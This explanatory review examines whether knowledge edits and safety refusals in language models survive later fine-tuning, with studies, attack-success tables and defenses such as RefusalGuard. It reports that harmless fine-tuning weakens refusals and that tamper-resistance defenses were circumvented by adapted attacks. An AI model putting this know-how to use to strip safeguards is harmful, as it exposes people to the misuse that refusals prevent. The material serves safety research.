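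Full fine-tuning hardly affected either method's 1,000 edits to GPT-J, and MEMIT's success rate on GPT-2 XL even rose. Cheng and colleagues think edits made together can interfere with one another, so erasing one may let another start working. They attribute GPT-J's stability to its large feed-forward matrices, but that can't be the whole explanation, because MEMIT's edits also survived full fine-tuning in GPT-2 XL, which has much smaller matrices.

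When further training erases an edit, the model doesn't always return to its old answer. One edit made a model say that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". A developer who retests a repaired model should therefore look for new faults as well as the old one.

### Why AlphaEdit's edits may be fragile

Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning easily overwrites AlphaEdit's edits because the edits lie in directions that the model hardly uses, so changing them doesn't raise the training loss. This conjecture doesn't explain why fine-tuning would change the edits in the first place. A gradient step changes a layer's weights only along the keys of the training text, so if that text doesn't use a direction either, the step doesn't change the weights along it.

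The edit could also fail because further training changes its key. In the two-dimensional example, the simplest ROME update had u = (1, 0), and protecting a nearby key exactly required u = (1, −0.75). If training in earlier layers shifts the edited key from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.2), the simple update keeps 90% of its effect and the protected one keeps 75%.

An experiment by Cheng and colleagues fits this explanation. They froze Llama 2's edited layers and trained only the others. The success rate still fell from 96% to 72% for 100 AlphaEdit edits, and from 100% to 60% for 1,000. The edited layers hadn't changed, so changes elsewhere must have made the edits fail, much as they do with a frozen patch.

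The paper also reports that training every layer did less damage than freezing the edited layers, leaving success rates of 98% and 90.55%. But its main results give those same figures for GPT-2 XL after DoRA. For Llama 2, the main results after LoRA and DoRA are 61% to 66% with 100 edits and 52% to 57% with 1,000. The comparison may therefore have used the wrong model's figures. If so, freezing the edited layers helped a little.

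### Edited facts compared with original knowledge

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found a clearer benefit from freezing layers. They compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts that GPT-2 XL already knew. Editing lowered the model's score on the known facts from 100% to about 80%, and the score stayed there whether the model was later trained on web text, simple factual statements, movie-review classification or instruction following.

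The edited facts started at 100% but faded more than the original knowledge. ROME and MEMIT did worst on three of the four tasks. ROME's edits lasted best when the later training used factual statements in the same format as the edits. Edits by MALMEN, which trains an editor network as MEND does, lasted about as well as the original knowledge on the other three tasks. A test on Llama 3 8B gave similar results.

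Wen and Zhang edited facts in an early layer of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. When they then trained only the layers after the 40th, the edited facts lasted as well as the original ones. When they instead trained a block of five layers, the edits faded most if the block was centered on the edited layer.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much more easily edited knowledge fades than original knowledge. Wen and Zhang selected only facts the model was very confident about, so each edit had to replace a strongly learned answer, and the facts used for comparison were among the least likely to fade.

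### Do safety edits last any longer?

All of these edits concern facts. No published study appears to have edited a language model to refuse harmful requests, using a method such as DINM or DELMAN, and then trained it further, so it's unknown how long such edits last.

The closest direct test uses image generators. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) edited models to reduce gender stereotypes, remove unsafe content or change how they depict particular things and people. They then fine-tuned them on unrelated images, such as cartoons. They conclude that edits generally do not survive, and recommend editing again after fine-tuning.

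Their results on stereotypes are less clear than this conclusion suggests. They generated 30 images for each of six professions and scored the gender balance, apparently on a scale where 0.5 is an even split. The edit moved the average score from 0.77 to 0.55. Full fine-tuning then moved it to 0.61, but a model with the same training and no edit scored 0.77, so most of the average effect survived. With three of the four training methods, the score for a profession shifted by an average of 0.115, but chance alone would produce shifts of about 0.10 with only 30 images per profession.

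In language models, the nearest evidence comes from code security. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, edited models using 710 pairs of vulnerable and corrected functions. The edits made the models' code more secure but less likely to work. They therefore trained the edited models further on programming, with a penalty meant to preserve the edits. This largely preserved the security gains and raised the share of programs that worked on the first attempt by 12 to 16 percentage points over UltraEdit, the best editing method they tested.

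A safety-related edit can survive further training if that training penalizes changes to the edited weights. But most people who fine-tune a model don't use such a penalty, and they don't know which weights an earlier developer edited.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

There is much more evidence about safety fine-tuning. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. Some versions had first received extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

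| Model and extra safety examples | Before | 100 harmless examples, full fine-tuning | 100, LoRA | 5,000, full fine-tuning | 5,000, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, none | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
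| Qwen, 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

Extra safety training reduced attack success to zero but didn't make the refusals last through further fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning on 100 examples, the Llama model trained with 256 extra safety examples answered more harmful requests than the one trained without them.

However, the full fine-tuning was harsh enough to damage general knowledge as well as refusals. On MMLU, the general knowledge test, the score of the Llama model without extra safety training fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. LoRA on the same 100 examples hardly changed that score and did much less harm to refusals. The LoRA results with 5,000 examples are more worrying, because the same model answered 44.8% of harmful requests even though its MMLU score was only about three points below the original.

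Filtering the training data helped only partly. Guo and colleagues used two methods to select the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Attacks on the Llama models trained on these examples still succeeded 53% to 71% of the time, compared with 63% to 83% for models trained on random examples.

### How unrelated training can reach safety

At first sight, this shouldn't happen. If refusal depends on 100 directions in a model with 8 billion weights, a random change would have only about one 80-millionth of its squared length in those directions. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation. They approximate the harm done by a small weight change Δ as

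½ΔᵀFΔ

where F, the Fisher matrix, measures how strongly each direction of change affects the model's output probabilities on safety examples. Their alignment instability condition has three parts:

- **Few sensitive directions.** Most of the effect on safety comes from a small number of directions.
- **A safe start.** The first training steps hardly move the weights in those directions.
- **Curvature coupling.** As the weights change, the training gradient turns toward the sensitive directions.

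Suppose a model has one weight w for a new task and one weight s that refusal depends on. Both start at 0, and the task loss is −w − 0.2ws. At the start, changing s has no effect on the loss, so training changes only w. Once w has grown, increasing s also lowers the loss, so s starts to grow. After a short training time t, w is about t and s is about 0.1t². If the harm is 50s², it is about 0.5 at t = 1 and 8 at t = 2, so doubling the training time multiplies the harm by about 16.

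Springer and colleagues prove that, under their condition, harm early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. So checking whether the first step avoids the sensitive directions isn't enough. In the small example, an engineer could fix this by removing the s part of every step. In a real network, the sensitive directions also turn as the weights change, so a defense that removes them has to keep recalculating them.

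The evidence supports only parts of this account. Springer and colleagues found the expected small number of sensitive directions, which agrees with measurements by Guo and colleagues. But Springer and colleagues didn't measure the coupling, because the calculation is too expensive, so they haven't shown that real training meets the full condition. They also measured how far each finished weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. This overlap mostly separated harmful datasets from harmless ones with full fine-tuning, but it didn't clearly predict harm with LoRA. The theorem therefore describes a way refusals could fail, but it's too early to call such failure inevitable.

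### Suppressed or removed?

Training can remove a behavior, or it can suppress the behavior and leave most of what produces it in the weights. If training has only suppressed a model's refusals, they are easy to restore, but a fault that a repair has only suppressed can also return easily.

Several results suggest that harmless training mainly suppresses refusals. Guo and colleagues restored them, bringing attack success back to 0% with ten safety examples after training on 100 harmless examples, and with 50 after training on 5,000. Starting each reply with "I'm sorry" lowered attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another, without changing any weights. The signal for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliance grew more.

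Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. An apology makes refusal the natural continuation, even if the model doesn't recognize the request as harmful. Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the gap between refusal and compliance words. But that state feeds directly into the logits, so copying it would restore most of the gap wherever the damage had occurred. The quick recovery is better evidence and matches the reversal of emergent misalignment with 120 good examples, although a model can also quickly learn to refuse too much. The ability tests after recovery were mainly multiple-choice, so they wouldn't reveal refusals of harmless requests.

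Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, found evidence that the internal structure behind refusals changes too. They identified a few directions in Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states that are associated with refusing. During standard fine-tuning, the part of the hidden state in those directions shrank by about a third on harmful prompts, while attack success rose from 7% to 41%. They then identified the directions again in the fine-tuned model and found that they had drifted by 0.31 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (at right angles), so much of the structure still overlapped with the original. This is compatible with quick recovery, since a model could relearn refusals from what remains.

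The same uncertainty applies to unsafe behavior that a repair is meant to remove. Bakman and colleagues cite studies in which models regained supposedly erased information after training on related data. Dong and colleagues suggest that only a strong edit erases unsafe representations, so a more permanent repair may also cause more of the repetition they found. Researchers could test for removal by comparing how much training it takes to bring the fault back with how much it takes to teach the fault to a model that never had it.

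### Protecting refusals during fine-tuning

RefusalGuard, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's method, tries to keep the refusal directions intact while a model learns something new. It freezes the original weights and trains small modules that adjust the hidden states. Training minimizes

task loss + λ‖P(h′ − h)‖²

where h and h′ are a hidden state before and after the adjustment, and P keeps only the part of the change in the refusal directions. If those directions consist of the first axis alone, a change of (0.3, 2) adds a penalty of 0.09λ. The model can change freely along the second axis.

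The table shows results after training on harmless data. Attack success is the range over three sets of harmful requests.

| Model and training data | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, math | 39–46% | 5–7% | 78.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, math | 34–39% | 3.5–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | 33–38% | 4–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
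| Llama 3.1 8B, general instructions | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

RefusalGuard prevented most of the loss of refusals but lowered task accuracy by 1.7 to 3.7 points. Freezing the original weights can't be the only reason it worked, because in a separate test on Llama, attacks still succeeded 41% of the time when the same modules were used without the penalty. A moderate penalty reduced that to 12% and lowered the score on ordinary tasks from 78.1% to 77.2%. The strongest penalty reduced attack success to 7% and the task score to 74.9%.

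The main limitation is that whoever fine-tunes the model has to use the method. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could apply it to every customer's model, but a developer who publishes the weights can't make anyone else use it.

Gentler training is a simpler option. Guo and colleagues tested a method called ASAM, which looks for weights where small changes hardly affect the training loss. After training on 100 harmless examples, ASAM lowered attack success from 63.6% to 32.7% on the Qwen model that had no extra safety training, but after 5,000 examples attack success was 60.3%. LoRA protected the model better, but its protection also weakened as the training set grew.

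### Repairing again, and resisting removal

Reapplying a repair after fine-tuning often takes little time or data. Sun and colleagues report that UltraEdit needs 50 to 100 seconds to edit models with up to 8 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues needed at most 50 safety examples. But side effects could accumulate over repeated repairs. In one of Guo and colleagues' Llama models, restoring refusals lowered accuracy on a yes-or-no reading test by 10.6 points.

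If a developer controls the whole process, it makes sense to fine-tune first and repair last. Cheng and colleagues also found that earlier edits made later fine-tuning somewhat less effective, which this order avoids. Repairing last doesn't help when customers fine-tune the model after release.

Other researchers have tried to train models to resist later changes. They simulate further training while still adjusting the model and reward weights that stay safe afterward. Bakman and colleagues used the same principle in reverse to build their fragile models. In their review of such defenses, they report that researchers later got around them with attacks adapted to each one.

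Deliberate attacks are a harder problem for those defenses than accidental damage, because anyone with a model's weights can train its refusals away. RefusalGuard also kept attack success low when its developers trained on harmful data, but an attacker would use a different training method. A developer who releases the weights therefore can't rely on a repair to last in other people's copies.
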